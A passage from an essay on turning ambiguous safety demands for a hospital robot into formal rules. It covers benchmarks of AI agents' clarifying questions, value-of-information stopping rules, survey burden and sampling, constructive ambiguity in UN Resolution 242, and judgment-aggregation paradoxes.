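Newer models still seldom ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that use a computer for simulated people, who leave some of their requirements unsaid, mostly in tasks that call for information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 about 12 per cent, and every other model at most 5 per cent.

Many of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 that all the models asked across the benchmark, 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were about no requirement. Even when an agent asked about a missing requirement on the information tasks, it went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases, whereas agents met the same requirements 61 per cent of the time when users made their original requests.

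Models may ask for too much clarification or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), a language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 per cent of the trials where it asked anything, and that Gemini models asked for too little in 31 per cent.

Poor judgement does the most harm when a task has several gaps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks with three to five gaps each, all of which an agent had to resolve to pass. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, solved 90.7 per cent of them when it had all the information, but 39.3 per cent when it had to decide for itself what to ask. On software repairs, its rate fell from 69.1 to 9.4 per cent.

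The chance of missing at least one gap accounts for most of the fall on the database tasks. Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps. If it noticed each gap independently, it would find all four in a typical task 14 per cent of the time. The benchmark allows three attempts, which raises the chance of finding all four at least once to about 36 per cent. The nurses' demand has more than four gaps, including unstated distances, speeds and exceptions.

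The gaps often became apparent only during the work. Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the database, but 11 per cent when it could only read the task. An engineer may likewise learn more by drafting a formula and trying it on the floor plan than by studying the nurses' sentence, so one round of questions at the start is unlikely to be enough.

Training changes how models ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for asking about real gaps and penalised irrelevant questions. Its questions and success rate both improved, and training on one of the two kinds of task helped with the other. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of incomplete instructions. Overall, it was right about whether to ask in 84 per cent of cases. An add-on can also help without retraining. *CONTRA* (2026)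 describes one for coding agents and reports that it finds more of the necessary questions than agents that decide for themselves.

### Simulated users who know the answer

Nearly all of these results depend on a simulated user who already has the right answer. The developer in the Lean study had the complete reference solution and its tests. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, the user had the full bug report and a list of the files to change. In HiL-Bench, a language model matches each question against a list of gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". The "non-technical user" in *ClarEval* (2026) is a set of scripts. ARTEMIS's questions about traces also went to a program that looked up the answers.

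Unlike such a user, a nurse may not know the answer. If the engineer asks how many seconds the robot may take to stop, any number she gives may be a guess.

A user may also give an answer that doesn't address the question. If asked whether the robot should stop at once or within two seconds, she might say that it should beep first. That is useful information, but it doesn't show which reading she meant, and a language model told to work her answer into the sentence may choose the timing itself. ClarifySTL asks the user to restate such an answer, but it can do so only if the software detects that the answer missed the question.

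She may also change her mind. She might say on Monday that one metre is far enough, then watch the robot pass a frail patient on Thursday and want two. A simulated user with a fixed reference can't do this, and the scoring doesn't allow for it either, because it is based on one right answer that existed before anyone asked.

All three differences suggest that the simulations overstate what questions achieve, but in one respect they may understate it. The simulated developer in the Lean study was limited to answering the question asked, in at most three sentences. A person may volunteer more, like the nurse who mentioned the beds at handover.

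Allaham and colleagues propose hiding parts of the reference from the simulated developer, or making its answers incomplete or inconsistent, to see how quickly the gains disappear. This test would require few resources and would show which methods tolerate bad answers, but it wouldn't measure how often nurses give them.

There is much less evidence from human respondents. ClarifySTL's ten specialists could answer its questions consistently. FlashProg's users were extracting data from text files, and the rule-writers in Feng and colleagues' study were co-authors of the paper. None of these studies had lay people clarify their own safety demands and then checked whether the formula matched what those people wanted.

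The engineer could run such a check without a reference formula by having the nurses judge 40 scenarios, translating their demand once with questions and once without, and counting how often each formula matches their judgments. If the nurses judged some of the scenarios again a month later, the engineer would also learn how much of the remaining disagreement came from the nurses changing their minds.

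## When to stop asking, and how to share questions among many people

A question takes up a nurse's time whether or not her answer improves the rule, so the engineer has to decide which questions are worth asking. A fixed limit on the number of questions doesn't help with this. The agent in Allaham and colleagues' study was allowed three questions per task and used all three on more than three-quarters of its tasks. Kiro's thresholds depend on how much the translations disagree, but not on how much harm a wrong choice would do. Decision theory offers a rule that takes both into account.

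### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the expected loss its answer would prevent. To calculate it, the engineer needs the probability of each reading and the loss from adopting one reading when the nurse meant another. She takes the expected loss of her best choice now and subtracts the expected loss that would remain after the answer. She asks if the result is more than the loss that asking would cause, and stops when no remaining question meets this test.

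Suppose a demand has a lenient and a strict reading, asking a question counts as a loss of 1 unit, and the nurse's answer always reveals which reading she meant, so there is no further loss.

| Probability of lenient and strict | Loss from wrongly adopting lenient | Loss from wrongly adopting strict | Expected loss if the engineer adopts lenient | Expected loss if she adopts strict | Value of the question | Decision |
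|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 | Ask |
| 95%, 5% | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | Stop |
| 95%, 5% | 100 | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | Ask |

The last two rows have the same probabilities, so a stopping rule based on confidence or entropy would treat them alike. They differ because in the last row a wrongly lenient safety rule might lead to a broken hip, while a wrongly strict one only delays some medicine. If the engineer couldn't reach the nurse, the same losses would justify adopting the strict reading once its probability passed one in eleven.

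An unreliable answer is worth less. If the nurse picks the wrong reading 10 per cent of the time, the three values fall to 2, 0 and about 3.6. The second falls to zero because a question has no value when no answer would change the decision. Even if she says "strict", the probability that she meant it is only 32 per cent, so the engineer would still adopt the lenient reading.

### Where the probabilities and losses come from

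The engineer could take the probabilities from repeated translations, giving 70 per cent to a reading that appears in seven samples out of ten, or she could prompt the model for estimates. Both methods measure what the model tends to produce, which may differ from what nurses tend to mean, so she should check the figures against past answers. If the model assigned 95 per cent to one reading in 100 past cases, and nurses chose the other in 30 of them, she should use probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent for the next such case. A question that seemed to be worth 0.5 is then worth 3.

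To estimate the losses, she can start by using the world model to estimate how often two readings would make the robot behave differently. If they differ only in impossible situations, such as the robot being on two floors at once, the loss is zero. The hospital then has to say how bad each difference would be, though rough figures are often enough. In the first row, the question is worth asking if the loss from a mistake is more than 3.3 units, and in the second if it is more than 20.

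She also has to count every delivery the rule will govern. A rule that needlessly delays each delivery by a minute wastes about 167 hours over 10,000 deliveries. Even if the chance of making that mistake is only 5 per cent, the expected loss is more than eight hours, while a question takes perhaps two minutes.

Overconfidence does the most damage when the losses are large. With the losses in the last row, the engineer stops asking once the strict reading seems less than 1 per cent likely. If the model's estimate is 0.5 per cent and the true figure is 5 per cent, she skips a question worth 5 units. If the model never produces the strict reading, that reading's estimated probability is zero, so the calculation gives no reason to ask about it, however great the harm. An open question at the start offers some protection against this.

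### From ranking questions to deciding when to stop

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) describes an early program that ranked clarifying questions by the expected usefulness of their answers. It was trained on 61,678 posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For each post, the program collected the questions people had asked about the ten most similar posts. To score a question, it estimated how likely each possible answer was and how much that answer would add to the post, multiplied the two, and added up the results for all the answers.

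The program outperformed simpler methods on 500 posts that experts had judged. Two experts seldom agreed on the single best question (0.15 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for full agreement), but agreed much more often on which questions were acceptable (0.58). An engineer therefore probably doesn't need to search long for the perfect question. But the method doesn't account for the burden of asking, so she can't use it to decide when to stop.

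*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the burden of asking. At each turn, a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, simulates possible answers to several questions, and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, the model acts. One test combined two guessing games, in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

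| Cost per question | Best competing method | Its score | Score of the value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best competing method changed with the penalty for asking a question, and the researchers could find it only by trying many settings. The value rule needed no tuning, although somebody still had to set the penalties and rewards. At the highest penalty, the rule did worse than asking no questions. A program that asks only when it expects to gain shouldn't lose on average, so the program probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals, but less well for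 diseases, where mistakes were more serious.

Users can also correct a program after it acts, which may be less trouble than answering a question first. The losses in the table of three cases assume that a wrong rule stays in force. If the nurse in the first case would instead notice the mistake within a day and have the rule changed, at a total loss of 2 units, asking first is worth only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units. The engineer should then adopt the likelier reading and wait for complaints. This policy would be sensible for a rule about how loudly the robot beeps, but not for one about how hard it may grip a patient, because the first sign of a mistake could be an injury.

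*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a program called REVOIR. On ambiguous factual questions, a rule that kept asking until entropy had fallen far enough was about as accurate as REVOIR, but with one of the models it needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections and needed less input in total, while the other methods needed more. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Letting an ordinary model reason for longer was no substitute, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low".

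Both programs look only one question ahead, which can make them stop too early. Suppose the robot may take a short cut through the children's ward only if the ward's senior nurse and the fire officer both agree, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing. Using the short cut without permission counts as a loss of 100 units, and avoiding it needlessly counts as a loss of 10. Whatever the nurse says, the engineer will avoid the short cut until she has heard from the fire officer, so the question to the nurse is worth nothing on its own. Asking both reduces the expected loss by 2.5 units, while the questions themselves add at most 2.

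Nguyen-Hien and colleagues experimented only with simulated users, and testing with real ones remains to be done. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret, a closely related quantity, to model when people ask for clarification and when they simply act.

### What questions cost the people who answer

The main drawback of asking a question is respondent burden, meaning the time, effort and irritation it causes the person who answers. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, but a nurse may find the tenth question more annoying than the first and give a worse answer.

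For *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) ran a web survey with a stated length of 10, 20 or 30 minutes and put the blocks of questions in random order. The longer the stated time, the fewer people started and finished. People answered later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly than earlier ones. Since the order was random, the content of the questions is unlikely to explain the difference.

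Other experiments found that longer questionnaires did less harm. For *The effects of questionnaire length on response rate, non-response bias*, Sandelin (2022) sent 8,000 residents of Gothenburg either 149 or 205 questions. The longer version lowered the response rate from 48.5 to 45.8 per cent, with the fall only in paper responses, but people didn't skip more questions or give up more often. Both versions were described as taking half an hour, so people who answered online probably couldn't tell which one they had, while those with a paper copy could see how thick it was. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaires of about 50 and 35 minutes in Austria and found only a slight difference in response rates.

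A dozen questions about a robot are therefore unlikely to put many nurses off, though judging a scenario takes more thought than ticking a box. Whether the engineer asks online, in person or by telephone may matter more. *Dropouts on the Web* cites average drop-out rates of about 30 per cent for web surveys and 15 per cent for those that recruit people from a list. For interviews in person or by telephone, the rate is usually under 5 per cent.

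People who stay may still put in as little effort as possible. Survey researchers, following a 1991 paper by Jon Krosnick, call this satisficing. Typical signs are arbitrary answers and a frequent "don't know". *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) adds that some people answer "no" to an opening question because they have learned that "yes" leads to more questions.

This habit could bias a safety rule. In the three scenarios about slowing down when someone is near, a nurse who always says the robot hasn't broken her rule gets the most lenient of the eight readings. If the engineer asks "What was wrong?" whenever the nurse objects, objecting takes more effort than approving, so a tired nurse has a reason to approve. The engineer can avoid this by asking for a reason after some approvals too. The engineer can also include a scenario that violates every reading, such as the robot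 hitting a visitor at full speed. If the nurse approves of it, she probably isn't reading the questions.

A language model could ask the follow-up questions in a chat. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) reports that chatbots' follow-up questions could produce more specific and detailed answers, though not for every question or group. Asking people to confirm the program's interpretation of an answer had little effect on how many dropped out or how they felt about the survey. The paper also suggests a "skip" button, so that people who might otherwise quit the survey can pass over a single question.

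### When the clarifying question needs clarifying

A nurse can misunderstand the engineer's question, just as the engineer misunderstood her demand. Many surveys require interviewers to read each question exactly as worded. If someone asks what a term means, the interviewer must repeat the question or say "whatever it means to you". This prevents interviewers from steering the answers, but it lets respondents interpret the same term differently.

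Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested the practice in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, an earlier conference paper by Conrad and Schober, gives the details. Professional interviewers asked 12 questions from government surveys, and respondents answered from invented floor plans, receipts and job descriptions, so the researchers knew the right answers. Half the cases were straightforward and half were complicated. In one complicated case, a respondent had to say how many half bathrooms a house had when one room contained a single fixture and the official definition required two.

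| | Exact wording only | Interviewer may explain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, straightforward cases | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, complicated cases | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview | 3.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

With six complicated cases per interview, the explanations produced about 3.5 more correct answers and added eight minutes, or one more correct answer for every 2.3 minutes. If only one case in twelve had been complicated, the explanations would have produced about 0.6 more correct answers. The interviews would still have been longer than those with exact wording, because interviewers also spent time explaining questions that respondents already understood.

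A quicker approach is to explain a term only when somebody asks. Schober, Conrad and Fricker found in *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?* that interviews done this way took between seven and eight minutes and gave intermediate accuracy. Accuracy was higher when interviewers could also explain terms unasked, because respondents didn't always realise that they needed help. Across all the versions, each extra minute raised accuracy in complicated cases by about seven percentage points.

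Complicated cases also seem common enough to matter outside the laboratory. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), interviewers asked 227 people across the United States the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. People whose second interviewer could explain the terms changed their answers more often than those who only heard the exact wording again, and gave reasons that fitted the official definitions better.

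An interviewer can also watch for hesitation. Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* summarises a 2012 study in which hesitant answers were less reliable than fluent ones, both face to face and by telephone. If a nurse says "well, er, no" to a scenario, the engineer has good reason to ask one more question.

The survey designers already had definitions, and the interviewers helped people apply them. The engineer can safely explain what a scenario shows, such as that the visitor is 1.5 metres away and facing the other way. But if she explains what "near" means, the nurse will answer using the engineer's reading of the word.

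### Dividing the questions among 5,000 people

Suppose the hospital wants to ask 5,000 patients, visitors and staff 12 questions. It can spare them most of the work by asking each person only three, chosen at random. It then collects 15,000 answers, or about 1,250 per question. *Power analysis for a linear regression model when regressors are matrix sampled* (2017) calls this multiple matrix sampling, or "questionnaire splitting".

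If the people who answer are a random sample and opinion is evenly split, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,250) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. With 5,000 answers to every question, it would be 1.4 points. The hospital thus cuts the work by three-quarters and doubles the margin.

The hospital could save more by collecting fewer answers on questions with a clear majority and more on close ones. If opinion is split 70 to 30, about 20 answers give a margin of error of 20 points, roughly enough to show which side is ahead. A split of 52 to 48 needs about 2,400. The hospital could start with a few hundred answers per question, then use the remaining slots for the close ones. It should decide in advance when to check the results, because frequent checking makes it more likely to mistake a chance early lead for a real one.

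Dividing the questions among many people leaves less information about how one person's answers combine. For example, the three questions about slowing down together separate eight readings. If half of the people want a distance of two metres and half want the robot to slow down at once, the share who want both could be anything from zero to 50 per cent. Only answers from people who were asked both questions can narrow that range. If each person answers three questions chosen at random, about 227 people answer any given pair, but only about 23 answer any given three.

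The hospital could instead print four fixed forms with three questions each. If one form contained all three questions about slowing down, 1,250 people would answer them together. But 54 of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 questions would never appear on the same form. *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) describes a design by Raghunathan and Grizzle that gives every pair to at least some people. If no one answers both questions in a pair, an analyst has to rely on an assumption about how the answers are related.

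Sharing questions among many people also makes it harder to follow up on an answer. If a porter says that the right distance depends on whether the person has seen the robot, the next question should go to him, and a question on somebody else's form can't replace it. The hospital could give each person two fixed questions and keep the third slot for a follow-up. Each fixed question would then get about 833 answers, and the margin of error would rise to 3.4 percentage points. *Skip sequencing* (2008) analyses whether to put a question to everyone or only to those who say yes to an opening question. The second option costs less, but it misses anyone who wrongly says no to the first question.

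People who don't reply can distort the result by far more than the margin of error. In Sandelin's survey, a little under half of the sample took part. If half of the hospital's 5,000 people reply and 60 per cent of them want a distance of two metres, the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, depending on what the others want. Getting more answers from the kind of people who already reply won't narrow that range much.

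Shorter forms may help with this, because long ones deter some groups more than others. In Gothenburg, the longer questionnaire cut the response rate among people aged 16 to 29 from 38.4 to 34.2 per cent, while the rate among those aged 30 to 49 barely changed. In a hospital, frail patients may well be the first to give up. If 500 of the 5,000 patients are frail, each question gets answers from only about 125 of them, with a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points. The hospital would therefore do better to seek out more frail patients, or to help them answer in person, than to send everybody else another question.

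### When one person's answer can serve for another

The engineer doesn't need to sample many people when a group shares a convention. To find out what "handover" means to nurses on the ward, for example, she can ask two or three of them. She can use their answer for the other nurses there, but not for the pharmacist, who may mean handing over medicines.

An answer about a person's own feelings carries over less well to other people. How close a robot can come before it frightens someone depends on her eyesight, her balance and her past experience, though other people's answers still help to predict hers. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* describes using the pattern of everyone's answers to predict how a person would answer questions she was never asked. Such predictions can help to estimate totals, but the hospital should not count them as real answers. If it has 1,250 real answers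 to a question and predicts the other 3,750, it still has far less information than 5,000 real answers would give.

In many of the cases in between, the engineer can decide whether to ask by estimating the value of the question. Suppose 19 of 20 nurses chose the lenient reading, and the engineer thinks the next nurse is about 95 per cent likely to choose it too. If a mistake either way would do 10 units of harm, asking the nurse is worth only 0.5 units, so the engineer can reuse the earlier answer. If wrongly adopting the lenient reading would do 100 units of harm, asking is worth 5, and the engineer should ask. The engineer should also ask a few of the people who would otherwise be skipped, since the first 20 nurses may all have worked the same shift. If the hospital buys a heavier robot, the old answers about distance may no longer hold for anyone.

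Consent is an exception and must be asked for even when the answer is predictable. If 99 of 100 patients have agreed to let the robot lift them, Mrs Osei will very probably agree too, but the engineer may not set her consent to "Given" on that basis. The decision is hers, so the hospital still has to ask her.

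## Agreements that depend on unclear wording

Suppose a committee of patients, nurses and visitors votes unanimously that the hospital's robot must not "endanger anyone". If an engineer asks each group what it meant, she may find that they agreed only on the wording. The patients, many of them unsteady on their feet, want the robot to stay a metre and a half away from people. The nurses also think passing close is risky, but they would accept the risk for urgent medicine, because a late dose can harm a patient too. The visitors think the robot can pass close safely if it moves slowly, but they would never put anyone at risk for a faster delivery.

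A question would show the engineer what each group meant. It would also show the committee that its members disagree, and they might then withdraw their support for the robot.

### Deliberate, accidental and deceitful ambiguity

Constructive ambiguity is unclear wording that people choose or tolerate so that those who disagree can accept it. Most people credit the term to the American diplomat Henry Kissinger. The people involved know or suspect that others read the words differently, and they put up with it. In accidental ambiguity, as with the water pumps, nobody has noticed a second reading.

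In a deceitful agreement, only one side knows that the wording is ambiguous. *The Forthright Negotiator Principle and Creative Ambiguity*, a post on a website about drafting contracts, describes a drafter who adds an ambiguous phrase while knowing that the other side misunderstands it. The forthright negotiator principle gives the other side some protection. If the evidence shows no shared understanding of a contract, a court may consider one party's understanding if that party had made it plain and the other knew or should have known of it.

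The same sentence can fall into any of these categories. "Don't endanger anyone" becomes a trick if the robot's manufacturer hears the patients say they are glad it will keep its distance, knows that it will pass them at 30 centimetres, and keeps quiet. Openness alone may not make the ambiguity fair. *Against Clarity Again with Some Stebbing* discusses Dražen Pehar's defence of ambiguity in diplomacy and accepts that a stronger or better-informed side may exploit it. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* calls ambiguity a potential force for good when people practise it "consensually". Patients who don't know that an engineer will have to choose a formula have not really consented to leaving the choice open.

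### Resolution 242

In June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai peninsula, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. That November, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967), the Council called for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". It also affirmed the right of every state in the area to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". The English text has no "the" or "all" before "territories", which leaves two readings:

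Withdrawal from all of them: ∀t (occupied(t) → withdraw(t))

Withdrawal from at least some: ∃t (occupied(t) ∧ withdraw(t))

Grammar alone does not settle which reading is right. The lawyer John McHugo compared the clause to a park notice that dogs must be on a lead near ponds, which plainly covers every dog and every pond. Supporters of the narrower reading reply that the Council had drafts with more explicit wording and did not adopt them.

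The delegates knew about the disagreement when they voted. Two days earlier, the Soviet delegate had told the UN Security Council that the central issue was withdrawal from "all the Arab territories". The *Security Council Official Records* (1967) show that on the day of the vote, India's delegate said his country understood the text to mean "all the territories", although the parties could still agree on mutual adjustments. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, called the wording clear but accepted that everyone had their own interpretation, saying that "each delegation rightly speaks only for itself". All 15 members then voted in favour. Afterwards, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, told the Indian delegate not to read extra words into the text, because the negotiators had left them out "deliberately and not accidentally" to avoid prejudicing anyone's position.

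France's delegate said that the French text, which is equally authentic, contained no ambiguity. It has "des territoires occupés", which normally means "from *the* occupied territories", while "de territoires occupés" would suggest only some of them. A writer can keep both readings in English by leaving out the article, but French has no equally neutral phrase, so the translators faced much the same problem as an engineer turning a demand into a formula. Others have argued that the English text should prevail because the delegates negotiated in English.

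George Brown, then British Foreign Secretary, later wrote that the resolution, which passed unanimously, could not have passed with either "the" or "all" in it. Under the resolution, the UN sent a representative to the region to promote a settlement. The resolution later served as a basis for Israel's peace treaties with Egypt in 1979, when Israel agreed to leave Sinai, and with Jordan in 1994, though nobody can say whether those treaties would have come about without it.

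The vote left open how far Israel had to withdraw, and governments and lawyers still dispute this nearly six decades later. Some of the people most affected had no part in the choice. Syria's delegate, who rejected the draft, complained that the Palestinians were absent from the debate. He also saw the draft's vagueness as its main defect, and quoted a news bulletin reporting that Israel "could live" with a text that set no timetable and did not specify the earlier armistice lines.

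### Agreeing on words and agreeing on cases

People can also agree in the opposite way, on what to do but not on the principle behind it. Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes try to agree on the result of a case and a fairly narrow reason for it, and need not share any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. He considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different views to show each other respect.

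Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" help people write a constitution, while agreements on particular practices help them live under it. The committee's vote for "don't endanger anyone" is an abstract agreement. A particular agreement would be that the robot must stop for a patient lying on the floor. Patients might want this out of fear and nurses out of professional duty, but the engineer can write the rule without knowing either reason.

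This is a reason to ask the committee about scenarios, since people can judge a scenario without defending a theory of danger. But people who agree on some cases may not agree on the next one. If the patients want the robot to stop because it frightens them, and the nurses want it to stop because it might run over a hand, they will disagree about a robot that stops in time but beeps loudly.

Organizations use ambiguity too. The communication researcher Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity is not a sensible measure of an organization's effectiveness. In his view, strategic ambiguity makes change easier and promotes "unified diversity", which lets people with different aims share a goal. It also reinforces what people already think of the speaker and preserves privileged positions. A hospital director who promises "safe robots" can please both the pharmacy and the patients' council, and can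 decide later what "safe" means, to the patients' disadvantage.

Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) note that some researchers see ambiguity as a resource when an organisation communicates its goals, while others see it as a lasting problem for people who try to act together. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises a workplace study which found that employees interpreted ambiguous messages in much the same way. They understood the messages as their managers told them to, and persuaded themselves that this was natural. Staff on a ward where the nurses defer to the senior doctor could likewise appear to agree on what an ambiguous message means.

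The effect of unclear wording also seems to depend on the type of document. At Owen's House, a collectively run organization, unclear job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis, while unclear bylaws let members reinterpret the organization's goals when it had to change to stay solvent. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that people can share a vague goal more easily than they can carry out a vague instruction, such as a specification.

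### The argument against asking

The case for leaving the committee's wording alone has four premises:

1. The members agree only on the words.
2. A clarifying question will reveal this to them.
3. Once they know, they may stop cooperating.
4. The loss of their cooperation would be worse than anything the unclear wording could cause.

If all four are true, the engineer should not ask.

The first premise may be false. The staff on a ward may all read the sentence the same way, as the engineers in Ribeiro's study read theirs, or their readings may differ only in cases that never arise.

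The second depends on how the engineer asks. She could question people separately and tell nobody what the others said. That would protect the agreement for a while, but the hospital would then be hiding a known disagreement from the committee. If it used that knowledge to choose the formula, the ambiguity would become deceitful.

Resolution 242 counts against the third premise. India announced its reading before the vote, and the resolution still passed unanimously. The delegates could cooperate because they had revealed their disagreement without resolving it. The agreement might well have failed if they had insisted on settling that disagreement in the text. But they were professional negotiators who badly wanted some result, and a frightened patient may not react as calmly to hearing that the nurses would let the robot squeeze past her.

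The fourth premise is hardest to defend in the case of a robot. A verifier needs a definite formula, so somebody has to choose one reading before the first delivery. If nobody asks the committee, the engineer settles the dispute, perhaps without knowing it exists, and each member goes on believing that their own reading was chosen.

Diplomats can leave a clause unclear because nothing happens under it until the parties act, and they can negotiate first. The robot, however, acts on its formula from the first day. Suppose it makes two urgent deliveries a day and passes 20 people on each. The patients and the nurses then disagree about up to 40 encounters a day, so they will probably discover the disagreement within a week, even if nobody asks. If they discover it because the robot has brushed past a frail patient, she will have good reason to feel misled. Not asking can therefore delay the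 dispute only briefly, and may make it worse.

### When majorities contradict each other

Once the disagreement is out, the committee might try to resolve it by voting on one question at a time. Take three statements:

- P: Passing close endangers people.
- Q: The robot may not endanger people, even to deliver urgent medicine.
- R: The robot may not pass close to people, even to deliver urgent medicine.

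Suppose everyone accepts that R holds exactly if P and Q both do. A patient, a nurse and a visitor answer as follows.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Visitor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Most people say that passing close endangers people, and most say that the robot may never endanger people, yet most would let it pass close with urgent medicine. If the engineer enters all three majority answers into a solver, it will report a contradiction. Even though everyone has answered honestly, the rule depends on which questions she asks. If she asks only about P and Q, she will ban the robot from passing close with urgent medicine, and if she asks only about R, she will allow it.

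Asking more people doesn't help. If 5,000 people divide equally among these three sets of answers, P and Q each win by two to one and R loses by two to one. The problem can be worse for a rule with more parts. If ten people vote on a ten-clause rule and each rejects a different clause, every clause wins 90 per cent of the vote, yet nobody accepts the whole rule. Tools that ask about one phrase at a time, or surveys that give different questions to different people, could produce such a rule without anyone noticing.

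Legal scholars first discussed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that it extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically linked in this way, no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group answers while meeting three modest conditions: accepting any consistent set of answers from each person, counting everyone equally, and settling every question by the same method. They compare the result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences.

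A group can escape the problem by dropping one of the conditions. It could vote on P and Q and derive R, which gives a rule that follows from the group's reasons but that two of the three members reject. It could instead vote on R alone, which gives a rule that most members want but no shared reason for it. Voting on R is close to what Sunstein describes, and it suits a verifier, which checks behaviour. It helps less when the engineer later has to decide a new case, such as a robot that carries urgent blood samples.

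The group may not need to escape, however, if its members disagree in an orderly way. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority answers are consistent if everyone can be lined up so that, on each question, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. The three members above cannot line up like this. The visitor is alone in rejecting P, the nurse is alone in rejecting Q, and the patient is alone in accepting R, so each of the three would need one of the line's two ends.

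If the visitor is persuaded that a little danger is acceptable for urgent medicine, he will answer no to all three. The members can then be ordered from most to least cautious: patient, nurse, visitor. The majority accepts P and rejects Q and R, which is consistent and matches the answers of the nurse, who is in the middle. Every vote is still two to one, so the committee disagrees as much as before, but it can now act on the result.

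### What clarifying does to disagreement

Clarifying questions can settle disagreements or reveal them. Two people who argue over whether the robot should "keep away" may end their dispute when they find that both would accept a metre. Two others who both voted for "don't endanger anyone" may discover that they disagree about what it means. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of the group's agreement was only about the wording.

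There is little direct evidence on this. De Bruijn and Dekkers tested whether rewriting made readers agree on a meaning, but not whether it made people agree on what they wanted. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) comes closer. It describes a tool for requirements that involve monitoring people, such as tracking factory workers in dangerous areas. Each person chooses from a list of 56 human values and explains the choice, and the tool scores the distance between two people's values from 0 to 1. A worker who cares about freedom and a manager who cares about authority score 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores.

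In a survey of 17 people, most of them researchers or engineers, 14 thought the tool was quite or extremely likely to make discussions with stakeholders more effective. These are opinions about a prototype, and the survey did not measure whether the tool changed how much people disagreed. Ten respondents would use it in the first workshops, but two thought that was too early because requirements change so quickly then.

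A hospital could test this effect. It would randomly assign people to 20 small groups, have half the groups work through clarifying scenarios before discussing the rule, and then ask everyone to judge the same new scenarios in private. It should also count how many groups still support the robot three months later. Asking only whether people endorse the rule's wording would favour the groups that never clarified it, because agreement on the words alone would count as success.

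### Handling a disagreement once it is visible

The hospital has several ways to proceed once it knows that the committee is split over urgent medicine.

| Approach | What the robot does with urgent medicine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the strictest reading | Stays a metre and a half from everyone | Medicine arrives late |
| Vary the rule by place | Keeps its distance on some wards and passes close elsewhere | Shared corridors remain in dispute |
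| Name a decider | Follows the decider's ruling | Some members lose |
| Record the disagreement | Follows a temporary rule | The dispute stays open |
| Leave that part unformalized | Leaves the delivery to a porter, or waits for a nurse | Staff have more work |

Adopting the strictest reading may stop the robot from doing its job, even though it seems a natural compromise. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, a robot 0.6 metres wide and a person 0.5 metres wide can be at most 1.3 metres apart, so the robot would have to pull into a side bay for everyone it met. If it waited 20 seconds for each of 20 people, a four-minute delivery would take almost eleven minutes. The nurses count late medicine as a danger, so by their reading this rule isn't strict. The rule also rewards exaggeration, because a patient who would be content with one metre gains by demanding two.

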